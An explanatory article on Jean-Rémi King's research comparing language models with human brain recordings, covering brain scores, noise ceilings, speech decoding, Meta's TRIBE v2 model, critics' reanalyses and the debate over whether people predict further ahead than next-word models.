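# Jean-Rémi King on what language models reveal about human minds

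## Who King is and how he compares a language model with a brain

Jean-Rémi King is a French neuroscientist who studies how the human brain processes language, largely by comparing brains with language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is a researcher of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. He is on secondment at Meta, where he leads the Brain & AI team. His homepage still listed both posts in May 2026.

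King studied psychology and artificial intelligence at the University of Hertfordshire from 2005 to 2008, according to his curriculum vitae. He left AI because it did not work, and his professors advised him to look for something "with a real future", he told the neuroscientist Stephen Wilson in *Deep learning algorithms, natural language processing, and the brain, with Jean-Rémi King*, an episode of the Language Neuroscience Podcast. He took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience in Paris under Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, decoding the brain activity of healthy volunteers and of patients with disorders of consciousness, and then spent three years at New York University. In those years he saw machine learning as a way to analyse messy data, "statistics on steroids", as he put it in The Decoder's *Meta Neuroscientist King*. The rise of deep learning around 2011 and 2012 drew him back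 towards AI as a subject in its own right.

Meta approached King in 2018. He says nobody ever told him why, but guesses that its fundamental research laboratory, FAIR, wanted people who thought differently from its computer scientists. The laboratory's practice of publishing its papers, code and models persuaded him. His research "is not directed top-down by Meta and is not designed for products", he told McCluskey (2022) in *Meta Is Building AI That Reads Brainwaves*, an interview for Time. The École Normale Supérieure's *Avis de soutenance HDR* (2026) announced that he would defend his habilitation, titled "In Search of the Neural Code of Human Languages", on 27 May 2026. This French examination qualifies a researcher to supervise doctorates.

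King thinks that language models come to process text in a way that partly resembles what the brain does, though nobody designed them to. But he thinks people predict further ahead and at more abstract levels than a model that guesses the next word, and that children learn language from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs. He concludes that current AI lacks something fundamental, and that studying the brain may help to find it.

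He presented an early version in a 2021 talk, *The convergence hypothesis*. In 2022 he co-wrote one announcement on Meta's website, Meta AI's *Studying the brain to build AI that processes language as people do* (2022), and wrote another, Meta AI's *Using AI to decode speech from brain activity* (2022). VentureBeat (2022) covered the first and Time covered the second. That September he was the guest on Towards Data Science's *Does the brain run on deep learning?* (2022). He gave longer interviews to Wilson in July 2023, The Decoder in March 2025, and StarTalk in August 2025, for *Mindreading with Jean Rémi-King*, hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. He gave his fullest account of the method to Wilson, a specialist in the field. He also gave a talk at the Collège de France, *In Search of the Neural Code of Language*. In 2026, after Meta released a model that predicts brain activity,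 he gave comments for *The brain in the machine*, an article on IBM's Think site.

### From metaphor to model

When King was a student, he told Wilson, people treated the word "neural" in "artificial neural network" as a figure of speech. The units of such a network add up numbers and pass on the result. Neuroscience had partly inspired these units and their arrangement in successive layers, but few researchers thought they could learn much about real neurons from them.

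King traces the change to vision research around 2014. He credits the laboratories of Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marcel van Gerven, James DiCarlo and Bertrand Thirion, which made much the same comparison at almost the same time. They gave AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, the same images that they showed to people in brain scanners or to monkeys with electrodes in the brain. Some groups checked whether pairs of images that produced similar responses in the network also did so in the brain. Others fitted a linear formula that predicted the brain's response from the network's. With both methods, King says, they found places in the brain whose responses varied from image to image much as the artificial units' responses did. There was "a lot of friction" over this, but researchers then tried the idea on hearing, movement, navigation and language.

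King gave this account from memory, as someone who joined the movement, but the distinction he draws is real. Unlike a metaphor, a model that makes numerical predictions can be wrong about a particular patch of cortex 200 milliseconds after a word. King told VentureBeat that the exchange between AI and neuroscience is "not just a metaphorical exchange with abstract ideas", and he described the aim as finding out when and where the two sets of data match or mismatch.

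### The comparison, step by step

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. After "once upon a", a good model gives "time" a high probability and "dog" a very low one. In training, the model makes these predictions over an enormous quantity of text, and after each one an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have given the actual next word a slightly higher probability. This method, called next-word prediction, needs no human labels because the text already contains the correct next words.

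The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an activation. Each layer combines the lists for all the words so far and passes a new list for each word to the next layer. The word "orange" starts with much the same list in "she peeled the orange" and "she painted it orange", but the two lists differ more in the deeper layers because the earlier words have changed them.

On the other side of the comparison are recordings of people who hear or read the same words. Each technique gives up something:

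| Technique | What it measures | Strength and weakness |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity | Precise in space, but only about one image every two seconds |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | A reading every millisecond, but blurred in space |
| EEG | Electric fields at the scalp | As fast as MEG, and also noisy |
| Electrodes inside the skull | Electrical activity at the site itself | Clear signals, but only from patients who need the surgery |

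MEG and EEG work only because many neurons in the cortex lie parallel to one another, so their tiny fields add up. King explained on StarTalk that the fields would cancel out if the neurons pointed in every direction. Most of the patients with electrodes have severe epilepsy. Surgeons implant the electrodes to find the source of the seizures, and some patients agree to listen to stories for research during about a week in hospital.

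King's team first gives people and the model the same story. For one of the studies behind the April 2022 announcement, the team used fMRI recordings of 345 listeners. The researchers then align the brain recordings with the model's activations in time, so that each moment of brain activity has a matching activation from a chosen layer. With fMRI, they must also account for the blood response, which lags by several seconds and blurs together the responses to neighbouring words.

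Then comes a linear regression. For each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue, the fMRI equivalent of a pixel), a computer looks for the set of weights that best turns the activation into the measured signal:

predicted signal = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here the *a*'s are the numbers in the activation and the *w*'s are the weights. Fitting to the brain data changes only these weights, not the language model.

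A regression with hundreds of weights can match almost any recording, including its noise, so the researchers fit the weights on one part of the data and use them to predict another. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and measured signal on this held-out part. It is 0 if the prediction is useless and 1 if it follows the signal perfectly. Repeating the procedure for every voxel and every layer produces a map of which layer best predicts each part of the brain.

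The restriction to a linear formula matters because the sound of a sentence already contains everything a listener needs to understand it, and a powerful enough algorithm could extract the meaning from the raw sound by itself. A weighted sum can extract very little, so if it predicts a voxel well from a layer's activations, the layer must already hold the relevant information in an accessible form. But the score is a correlation, as King reminded Wilson. It cannot show that the brain uses the activity it predicts, so he thinks studies of patients with brain damage remain as relevant as before.

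### How good is a good score?

Brain scores are often small, and the same score can seem impressive or poor. In an invented example, a volunteer hears a story while a scanner records 1,000 fMRI images. The researchers fit the weights for one voxel on 800 images, predict its signal in the other 200, and find a correlation of 0.1 between the predicted and measured signals. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the signal's variance that the prediction accounts for, which here is 1%.

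But much of a voxel's measured signal is noise from the scanner, the heartbeat and small head movements, which no model of language could predict. Suppose even a perfect model would score only 0.2 on this recording. This is the noise ceiling, and the model has reached half of it. In terms of variance, the ceiling is 4% and the model has reached a quarter of it. So one researcher could correctly report 1% and another 50% for the same result.

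Nobody has a perfect model with which to measure the ceiling, so researchers often estimate it from other people. They predict one volunteer's brain activity from that of the other volunteers who heard the same story, and treat the result as the best that any model could do. King distrusts this estimate because the other volunteers' recordings are noisy too, so it can be too low. His team's models have several times beaten the ceiling the team had estimated for them.

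The estimate also depends on choices that differ between laboratories. Wilson raised a well-known study by Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, in which the best models came close to 100% of the ceiling, whereas King's own models do not. King said Schrimpf's group analysed the 10% of voxels that were best for the purpose and extrapolated its ceiling to a larger group of volunteers, while his team used all voxels and did not extrapolate. If he is right, we can learn rather little about the models from the gap between the two results.

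His last objection applies to language in particular. Vision researchers can show someone the same picture many times and measure how much of the brain's response repeats, but King argues that this doesn't work for sentences. He cites work by Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz from the early 2000s in which the prefrontal cortex responded less when people heard a sentence again, even minutes later. King's intuition is that people work out the structure of a sentence once and afterwards recognise it more or less as they would an idiom. If so, people process the sentence differently the second time, and comparing the two responses is a poor way to estimate how much of the first was noise.

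King says reviewers used to reject his team's papers for lacking noise ceilings. He now tells his students to ignore the ceiling until the end and to report the raw score, which another laboratory can check. He does not want to abolish ceilings, and doing so would be a mistake. Raw scores can be compared reliably only between laboratories that use the same recordings, because a noisier scanner lowers every model's score. A reader who sees only a raw score of 0.1 also cannot tell whether the model is poor or the data are. It is sensible to report both the raw score and the ceiling, and to explain how the ceiling was calculated.

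### Reading minds

The same method can also work in reverse, from brain activity to words. In work King announced in August 2022, his team used EEG and MEG recordings of 169 volunteers listening to speech. Given three seconds of brain activity, the system had the right answer among its ten best guesses up to 73% of the time, with a vocabulary of 793 words. The work was meant as a first step towards helping people who cannot speak after a brain injury. The hosts of StarTalk asked him several times about an obvious worry that such work raises.

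King said that mental privacy is a proper subject for public discussion but that the technology has not yet changed the risk. Researchers can decode what a person sees or hears and some of the movements they are trying to make, but they cannot extract a password or follow a train of thought. He attributed these limits more to the signal than to the software, and called the signal's physics "the main constraining factor". The brain responds more weakly when people imagine an apple than when they see one, and reconstructions of what they imagine are better than chance but unconvincing. Researchers can average out noise when the same event repeats, but a passing thought happens only once. MRI also requires a very strong magnetic field, which rules out a consumer device.

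One host imagined a government using such a scanner in an interrogation. King replied that a state with those intentions would not need an MRI, but that scientists should work out how such a risk could arise. He also noted that the EU's data protection regulation limits the use of brain recordings and that France forbids their use for marketing.

Better software and more recording can extract more from MEG signals than King's remarks about their limits might suggest. In June 2026 Meta reported a new version of Brain2Qwerty, a system that reconstructs sentences from MEG while people type them. King had co-written the paper on the first version. According to Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), nine volunteers typed for ten hours each, and the system got 61% of words right on average and 78% for the best volunteer, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods. Part of the improvement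 came from a language model that used context to correct the noisy output, and accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data.

Yet the same project provides good evidence for his side. Meta also tried EEG, which is cheaper and more portable than MEG, and The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports error rates of 29% of characters with MEG and 65% with EEG. MEG, the more accurate technique, needs a machine that fills a room. Typing is also movement, which King had already listed among the things researchers can decode, and every keystroke gave the system a correct answer to learn from. Private thoughts come with no such labels, so a decoder for them would have nothing to learn from even if the signal were clean.

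## Are language models good models of the brain?

King thinks language models are, in part, good models of the brain. On StarTalk, he explained that his team mostly studies models that other people built for other purposes. The team finds that training a model to chat, or to tell cats from dogs, also makes its activations more like brain activity. King called next-word prediction a "surprisingly arbitrary or even mundane" task. He infers that if such a task leads a machine to representations like those in our heads, then some general principle pushes brains and machines along a similar path.

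He was quick to add that "we are in a field of differences". The resemblance impresses him because the architecture, the data and the training all differ. He has a point. If two students who have never met and who used different textbooks give the same unusual answer, they probably both found it in the problem. But this reasoning only works for unusual similarities, because any two systems that process the same sentence will have some trivial things in common, such as starting and stopping when the sentence does. Much of the argument over King's position is about how much of the resemblance is trivial in this way.

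King also told The Decoder that concepts such as reasoning and thinking "may need to be re-evaluated" in light of what deep learning can now do, though he did not offer new definitions. He said that AI had not changed his own view much, because he already believed that thinking must be grounded in physics, and that he was not an expert on models built to reason. Brain scores cannot settle whether these concepts need re-evaluating, because people in the studies below only listen or read and are not asked to reason.

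### Two founding studies

By 2021, researchers knew that some language models matched the brain better than others, but not why. The models they could download differed in architecture, training data and size all at once. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) avoided this problem by training 36 versions of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with 4, 8 or 12 layers and various widths. Half learned to predict the next word, and half to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. All of them trained on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia. They saved each network at about 100 points in its training, which gave them some 3,600 networks, from untrained to fully trained.

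They compared these with recordings of 102 Dutch speakers, who read isolated sentences one word at a time, for an hour each in an fMRI scanner and a MEG machine. The better a network was at predicting words, the higher its brain score tended to be. The correlation was 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG, rising to 0.81 and 0.86 for the middle layers, which matched the brain best. When the researchers analyzed all the networks' properties together, accuracy at word prediction mattered more than depth, width or amount of training, though these had effects too. Schrimpf's group reached a similar conclusion at the same time.

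The scores were tiny. A middle layer of one typical network reached 0.048 in fMRI, against an estimated noise ceiling of 0.060. In MEG it reached 0.041, above the ceiling of 0.020, which illustrates why King distrusts ceilings. Every language network in the study learned to predict words of one kind or another. The study therefore shows that networks that predicted words better tended to have higher brain scores, but it cannot show that training on a different task would have produced lower ones.

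Another drawback of text models as models of people is that they receive ready-made words, and far more of them than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022), King's team therefore used wav2vec 2.0, a network that takes in raw sound. During training, an algorithm hides parts of a recording, and the network has to choose the correct content for each gap from a set of candidates. The network develops the code for these candidates itself, so it learns what to predict as well as how to predict it. The team trained it on about 600 hours of speech and compared it with fMRI recordings of 412 people listening to audiobooks in English, French or Mandarin.

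The main result was a map of which transformer layers best predicted activity in which brain regions. The first layers best predicted the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex. Deeper layers best predicted regions further along, in the temporal lobe and then in the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. The network's training had not involved brain anatomy. King told Wilson that he was "instantly shocked" by the map, because in his experience fMRI studies usually produced a scatter of blobs that were hard to interpret. Wilson pointed out that it bears on an old dispute about whether speech processing mainly runs forwards or backwards from the auditory cortex. The map showed it running both ways.

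### Untrained networks and very large ones

A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, already gets a substantial brain score. King brought this up with Wilson himself and said it had worried him. In the temporal regions that process speech, Millet and colleagues found that an untrained wav2vec 2.0 reached 67% of the score of one trained on the listener's own language. A network trained only on sounds other than speech reached 87%. Across the whole cortex, training on speech instead of other sounds added only 0.002 to the correlation, and training on the listener's own language added another 0.002. Caucheteux and King found the same with text. Their untrained networks averaged 0.019 in fMRI, about a third of the best trained network's score.

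King first suspected a mistake in the analysis. He told Wilson his hunch is that sound has structure in time, and a network that preserves this structure will turn it into features a linear formula can use, even if its weights are random. But he said he does not know why untrained networks score so well. Whatever the reason, a high brain score alone is poor evidence that a model has learned what people learn. King's argument depends on how much training raises the score, so anyone reporting a trained network's score should also report the untrained network's.

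In the 2022 study, the brain scores of next-word predictors peaked when the models guessed 32% of words correctly for fMRI and 43% for MEG. The most accurate networks guessed 46% correctly and had significantly lower scores. In March 2025, King told The Decoder that larger models tend to be more brain-like, but only because they are better at language, and that a large model with poor training does not resemble the brain. On StarTalk that August, he said that the similarity tends to break down in the largest and best models. Both statements are consistent with similarity rising as models improve, then flattening or falling.

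*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) supports the curve and suggests a reason for it. AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. Brain scores rose as the models learned the rules of language, and were less closely linked to the models' knowledge of the world and ability to reason. Size did not reliably predict the score once the researchers gave every model the same number of features for the regression. The link between word prediction and brain scores weakened once the models passed human proficiency in language. On this account, it weakened because the models had also learned things that the language network, the set of brain regions that specialise in language, does not handle.

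Caucheteux and King had guessed at another explanation, that the models had become too good at "an inappropriate objective". Both explanations could be true, but it should be possible to test each one. If next-word prediction is the wrong objective, a better one should raise scores within the language network. If the models now do more than the language network does, their scores should keep rising in brain regions that handle knowledge and reasoning.

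Size does seem to help a model's layers match the order of the brain's responses to words. In the NeurIPS paper *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (2025), Raugel, King and colleagues compared 22 language models with the brain activity of people who heard ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched the brain's early responses to a word, and deeper layers best matched its later ones. This order held for transformers and for recurrent networks, which process words one after another, but it depended on the model's size and on how much preceding text the model had. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, working outside King's team, also found that the order of the layers corresponds to the timing of brain activity in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025).

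The order of the layers is better evidence for King than a high score, because a single crude feature could raise every layer's score but could not easily put the layers in order. Wilson had suggested that the order might arise just because deeper layers combine longer stretches of sound. King replied that this is built into the first part of wav2vec 2.0 but not into its transformer layers, each of which has access to the whole recording window. Those layers have to learn to start with nearby sound. This answers the objection that the designers built in the order, although untrained networks show a weaker version of it. Brains and models may still share little more than a progression from short stretches to long ones. That would be a general principle, but a less exciting one than King's remarks suggest.

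### What else could produce a brain score

The critics' best evidence comes from *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed three sets of recordings that Schrimpf's group had used, concentrating on one in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. Brain responses a few seconds apart look alike, partly because blood flow changes slowly. If researchers shuffle the data before choosing which part to hold out, most of the held-out responses have close neighbours in the part used for fitting, and a formula can predict them well just by reproducing those neighbours. Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that encoded only closeness in time, and with shuffled data it predicted brain responses better than the language models did.

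They then held out unbroken stretches instead, which rules out that shortcut. Untrained models now explained nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage explained. This gives a mundane answer, at least for these recordings, to the question that King could not answer. For trained models, length, position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score, and context and sentence structure added only a little.

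The shuffling problem applies less to King's own work with Caucheteux, which used unrelated sentences and never divided a block of five between fitting and testing. The problem of simple features is harder to dismiss. Caucheteux and King found that their language models predicted activity even in early visual cortex, and explained this partly by the models' activations encoding where a word falls in a sentence. They also reported that middle layers predicted activity in the inferior frontal cortex better than a plain list of word meanings did, by 0.016. But middle layers carry word position as well as context, so this gain could come from either. Comparing trained with untrained networks deals with position, but then the gain could come from word meanings. Neither comparison isolates what a reader does when combining words into a sentence, which is what most people would want a model of language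 to explain.

Vision researchers knew the order of the brain's visual areas before they compared them with a network, so they could check the match against that order. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that nobody understands the stages of language processing well enough to do the same. Researchers have no agreed test for distinguishing a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

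David Poeppel, who supervised King's postdoctoral work in New York, has a more basic objection. According to King, he complains that the models have billions of parameters, that the comparison is just "a huge regression", and that nobody understands anything inside the models. King replies that the parameters are the wrong place to look. The training objective of wav2vec 2.0 fits in one equation, and it trains the network both to predict and to learn what to predict. With this objective and some recordings, the network develops a hierarchy that follows the same order as the cortex.

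The reply is reasonable, since a simple principle can explain complicated things, as natural selection does. But biologists accept natural selection because it explains a great many particular facts, and King's equation has not done so yet. It offers a reason why a network might develop useful representations, but doesn't explain what they represent, or why the untrained network matches the temporal lobe two thirds as well as the trained one. Millet and colleagues themselves called for a systematic interpretation of what the model and the brain share.

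### TRIBE v2

In March 2026 King's team released TRIBE v2, a model that made this dispute more pressing. It takes in video, sound and text and predicts the fMRI response across the whole cortex and in several deeper structures. Existing AI models first turn each input into activations, which a transformer then combines to predict the brain's response. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project used over 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people. The team trained the model on data from only 25 of them, who had each spent many hours in a scanner, and tested it on data from the other 695.

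TRIBE v2 estimated a group's average response better than most individual volunteers' recordings did, even for people and films that were not in its training data. In the cleanest dataset, its correlation with the average was near 0.4, about twice that of the typical volunteer. After further training on up to an hour of a person's data, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model fitted from scratch. Its accuracy was still rising as the team added data.

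The team also ran classic experiments on the model instead of on people. When shown pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, the model predicted activity in the regions that neuroscientists associate with each. It also predicted that the language network would respond to speech, and that activity would lean more to the left hemisphere for sentences than for lists of words. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) called the model a "digital twin" of neural activity with which researchers could test theories "without requiring human subjects", but later qualified this claim with the phrase "in every experiment".

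The evidence supports the modest version of the claim. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 on the charts from an earlier study of human volunteers. The model got the direction of 11 out of 14 effects right, mostly in visual areas. Guessing would get about seven. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested it on even older textbook findings. In people, each half of the visual field drives the opposite side of the visual cortex, and neighbouring pitches drive neighbouring patches of auditory cortex. TRIBE v2 predicted neither, although the same analysis easily recovered both maps from a dummy model that contained them. It did place 22% of the most motion-sensitive points in the right area, which makes up 0.42% of the cortex.

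The visual map is missing because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole picture, which discards the position of everything in it. Strawa found no such explanation for the missing map of pitch. A model can evidently predict responses to films very well and still fail to reproduce some of the best-established facts about the cortex.

TRIBE v2 also gives King less support than one might expect. His argument for shared principles depends on models that were never trained on brain data and on a linear formula too simple to account for much of their predictive success. TRIBE v2 uses a nonlinear transformer trained on brain recordings, so some of its success must come from this extra training. It therefore explains less than King's earlier models, even though it predicts more.

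His critics point to this gap. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Karl Friston, a theorist at University College London, told IBM that large generative models may be fine engineering, but "by construction, they cannot advance our understanding of the brain". Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that people keep confusing prediction with understanding.

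Kording and Pavlick are right about TRIBE v2 as it stands, but Friston goes too far, because a model that researchers can retrain and take apart is useful even if they do not fully understand it. Millet and colleagues used a black box to find out whether a network must be trained on speech, or on a listener's language, to match that listener's brain. D'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE v2 without one or more of its inputs and found that combining them improved its predictions most, by up to 50%, where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Other laboratories can test that claim about the brain.

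The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on models of this kind. The neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in November whether such models will explain anything.

### What would settle it

Computing more brain scores on the same recordings will not settle the question, because very different models can score equally well. The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), about Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the pioneers of these comparisons in vision, points to another approach. Researchers should look for cases in which rival models make different predictions, and then record brain activity in those cases. This has already worked in vision. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network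 Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used each model to design images meant to control the firing of neurons in monkeys, and some models' images did this better than others'.

For language, the obvious rival is the set of simple features that Feghhi and colleagues used. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same length and the same words, so a model based on length, position and word meanings predicts much the same response to both, whereas a language model can predict different responses. Researchers could choose hundreds of such pairs, publish each model's predictions and then scan new volunteers. If the language model's predictions were more accurate, it would be hard to attribute that to trivial causes such as sentence length. TRIBE v2 could face the same kind of test. Reproducing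 famous experiments is a good start, but a surprising prediction that later came true would be stronger evidence than any number of reproductions.

Even that would be a correlation, and researchers would still need evidence from brain damage. Models are easy to damage. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends disturbing and altering them much as biologists do with laboratory animals, and *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) concerns models with deliberate damage. Aphasia is the loss of language after a brain injury. Comparing damaged models with patients is hard. Researchers would have to damage the part of a model that best predicts a given brain region, record which sentences the model then gets wrong, and check whether patients with an injury to that region get the same ones wrong. TRIBE v2 cannot yet help with this because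 its training data came only from healthy brains.

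## Do people predict further ahead than language models?

King thinks people anticipate ideas several words before they hear them, whereas developers train a standard language model only to guess the next word. In its April 2022 announcement, Meta AI described people as predicting "the next idea".

King explained the difference to Wilson with the sentence "Great, your paper is not rejected". Someone who hears "great" expects good news and might guess that the paper "is accepted". They have the right idea, but the word after "is" turns out to be "not", so next-word training would treat the guess as a mistake. King would like training to also reward predicting the right idea.

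He also imagined a network that completes a picture of a zebra pixel by pixel. It can continue a black stripe for a while, but soon it can't predict whether the next pixel is black or white. The safest guess is halfway between, so it makes the rest of the zebra grey. It would do better to predict whole stripes than single pixels. He compared next-word training to teaching a child to ride a bicycle by looking only at the ground in front of the wheel. The child would avoid the stones and, with enough riding, might even learn every turn in the city, but would learn slowly.

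The zebra is a poor analogy for a language model. Grey is the best guess only for a network that must commit to one value and is penalized more the further that value is from the truth. A language model can give "accepted" a probability of 60% and "not" 10% without blending them. If "not" comes next, the model can still expect good news when it predicts the following word. The bicycle is a better analogy because it concerns efficiency, and King accepts that models do learn the city this way. But he also claims that people's brains hold expectations that models lack, and his team looked for them in brain recordings.

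### Adding the future to a brain score

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, used fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories. The 27 stories lasted from 7 to 56 minutes, and each person heard about 26 minutes on average. The language model was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the researchers mostly used the eighth of its twelve layers. GPT-2's brain score peaked at 0.23 in the temporal lobe, which was 60% of the estimated noise ceiling.

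They then gave the regression a look at the future. Alongside the activation for the current word, they added GPT-2's activations for a window of seven words, most of which the listener had not yet heard. The forecast score is the resulting gain:

*F*(*d*) = *R*(*X* and the window ending *d* words ahead) − *R*(*X*)

Here *R* is the brain score and *X* is the activation for the current word. For the word "once" in "once upon a time there lived a poor miller", the window at *d* = 8 contains "a time there lived a poor miller". If *X* captured everything in the brain's response that a language model could account for, the window would add nothing and the forecast score would be zero.

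The score was highest at eight words, or about 3.15 seconds of speech, where the window raised brain scores by 23% on average. The window also covers the six words before the eighth, so this doesn't mean that people guess the eighth word. Replacing the window with random activations gave no improvement.

The best distance was slightly longer in frontal regions than in temporal ones, as King expected. It was 0.9 words longer in the inferior frontal gyrus than in the front part of the superior temporal sulcus. That is about a third of a second, and the scanner took only one image every 1.5 seconds. With 304 people, the difference can be statistically solid, but it is weak evidence that one region predicts much further ahead than another. The gradient in abstraction was clearer. The best layer for the added words was 2.5 layers deeper in the angular gyrus, a parietal region, than in Heschl's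 gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex.

The researchers also separated grammar from meaning. For each word, a program generated ten continuations with the same grammatical structure as the real one but different content, such as "remains so true" and "appears so small". Averaging GPT-2's activations over the ten kept what they shared, which was mostly grammar. Subtracting this average from the real activation left mostly meaning. The forecast score for meaning peaked at eight words ahead, across frontal and parietal regions. The score for grammar peaked at five words ahead, in superior temporal and left frontal regions, and adding the grammar of more distant words made predictions of brain activity worse. This fits the "not rejected" example, in which a listener can foresee the gist but not the sentence that will express it.

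Finally, the team trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia to predict both the next word and a latent representation of the word eight places ahead. This representation was the activation that an unchanged copy of GPT-2 would produce for that later word, and the model's prediction had to resemble it more than it resembled 2,000 others. Brain scores were a little over 2% higher in frontal and parietal regions than with a GPT-2 trained further on next words alone, but not significantly higher in auditory regions. King told Wilson that he found this experiment less conclusive than the forecast scores because it was "deep learning magic".

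### A love-hate relationship with predictive coding

The paper presented these results as support for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input at several levels, compares the predictions with what arrives and learns from the errors. Two years later, King told The Decoder that he and many colleagues have a "love-hate relationship" with the theory.

King likes the theory's central idea, that a system can develop useful representations of the world just by reducing its prediction errors. He thinks the success of AI suggests that this may be sufficient for intelligence, even if it isn't necessary, and says nobody fully understands why. But he complains that the theory is hard to make precise enough to test. He said that Karl Friston, who did much to popularise it, has original ideas but tends to hide them behind "dense, often cryptic mathematics". King has no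 favourite theory of the brain and prefers to look for useful parts in the big ones.

His complaint applies to his own study too. A forecast score can show that brain activity is related to later words. Predictive coding also requires the brain to register an error when an unexpected word arrives and to adjust its expectations, and the study measured neither. Even if the 2023 result does show prediction, it is only indirect evidence for predictive coding.

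### Do later words reveal a prediction?

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that people predict. Readers spend less time on predictable words, and people in conversation often reply with no gap at all, so they must start preparing an answer before the other person finishes. The critics doubt that brain scores can show what people predict or how far ahead.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, compared 97 representations of language with fMRI recordings of five people who had each heard about five hours of podcasts. The representations came from language models, translation systems and simpler tools. They confirmed that representations better suited to predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.847. But brain scores also rose with how useful a representation was for reconstructing the other 96. The same was true for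 reconstructing one from an English-to-German translation system, though the listeners were presumably not translating the podcasts into German. Antonello and Huth suggest that predicting words is one good way to discover features that are useful for almost anything to do with language. A brain would need such features whether or not it predicted words.

This means we can't infer that the brain predicts the next word from the fact that better predictors match the brain better. It is a good argument against Schrimpf's group, which drew that inference, but King told Wilson he very much doubts that the brain learns by next-word prediction. Antonello and Huth also found that GPT-2's late layers, which are best at predicting the next word, explained less brain activity than its middle layers almost everywhere. King can accept that result, since he thinks the brain predicts something more abstract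 than words.

Their explanation does apply to the 2023 study, though. If someone is listening to a story about a shipwreck, later words such as "lifeboat" and "drowned" help describe a situation the listener has already understood, so adding them could improve the regression even if the listener predicted nothing. The gradient has a similar explanation. Earlier research found that frontal and parietal regions combine information over longer stretches of language than auditory regions do, and more distant words may help describe a longer stretch.

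Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They were responding to *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, a 2022 study that recorded brain activity from electrodes inside the skull. In that study, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues found that a model's encoding of a word predicted brain activity up to two seconds before the person heard the word, and did so better for predictable words. They concluded that the brain had been predicting the word.

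Schönmann and colleagues reproduced both effects with MEG. They then replaced the brain recording with the sound of the story, which cannot predict upcoming words, and both effects appeared again in natural speech. The effects arise because neighbouring words depend on each other, so someone who knows that a word is "Holmes" can guess that the previous one was "Sherlock". A regression can exploit this even if each word's encoding is a random list of numbers. The effects in the sound remained when the researchers removed repeated word pairs, and when they subtracted from each encoding whatever the previous word's encoding could predict.

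We therefore can't conclude that the brain expected a later word just because that word's encoding predicts earlier brain activity. Schönmann and colleagues did not reanalyse the 2023 study, whose regression already includes the current word and so measures only what later words add. This offers some protection, but probably not enough, because subtracting the previous word did not remove the dependencies.

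Two of the 2023 results are harder to explain in this way. When Caucheteux and colleagues replaced the true later words with words that GPT-2 had generated, the gain was smaller but followed a similar pattern. GPT-2 generated those words from the earlier text alone, so they could not leak what the listener was going to hear. The retrained GPT-2 also received no future words when the researchers computed its brain score, which makes the retraining experiment better evidence than King suggested. But neither result rules out feature discovery, because the generated words could still describe the situation better, and the second training goal could have taught GPT-2 generally useful features. The improvement from retraining was also only about 2%.

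Azizpour, Westner and colleagues challenged the 2023 study most directly in *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024). They applied much the same method to faster recordings, using MEG from three people who each heard ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories and electrode recordings from nine patients who heard a 30-minute podcast. Adding the next word's encoding improved the score only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, by which time the next word had usually started. Adding previous words improved it immediately. The recordings therefore showed signs that the brain keeps past words in memory, but no sign that it predicts future ones.

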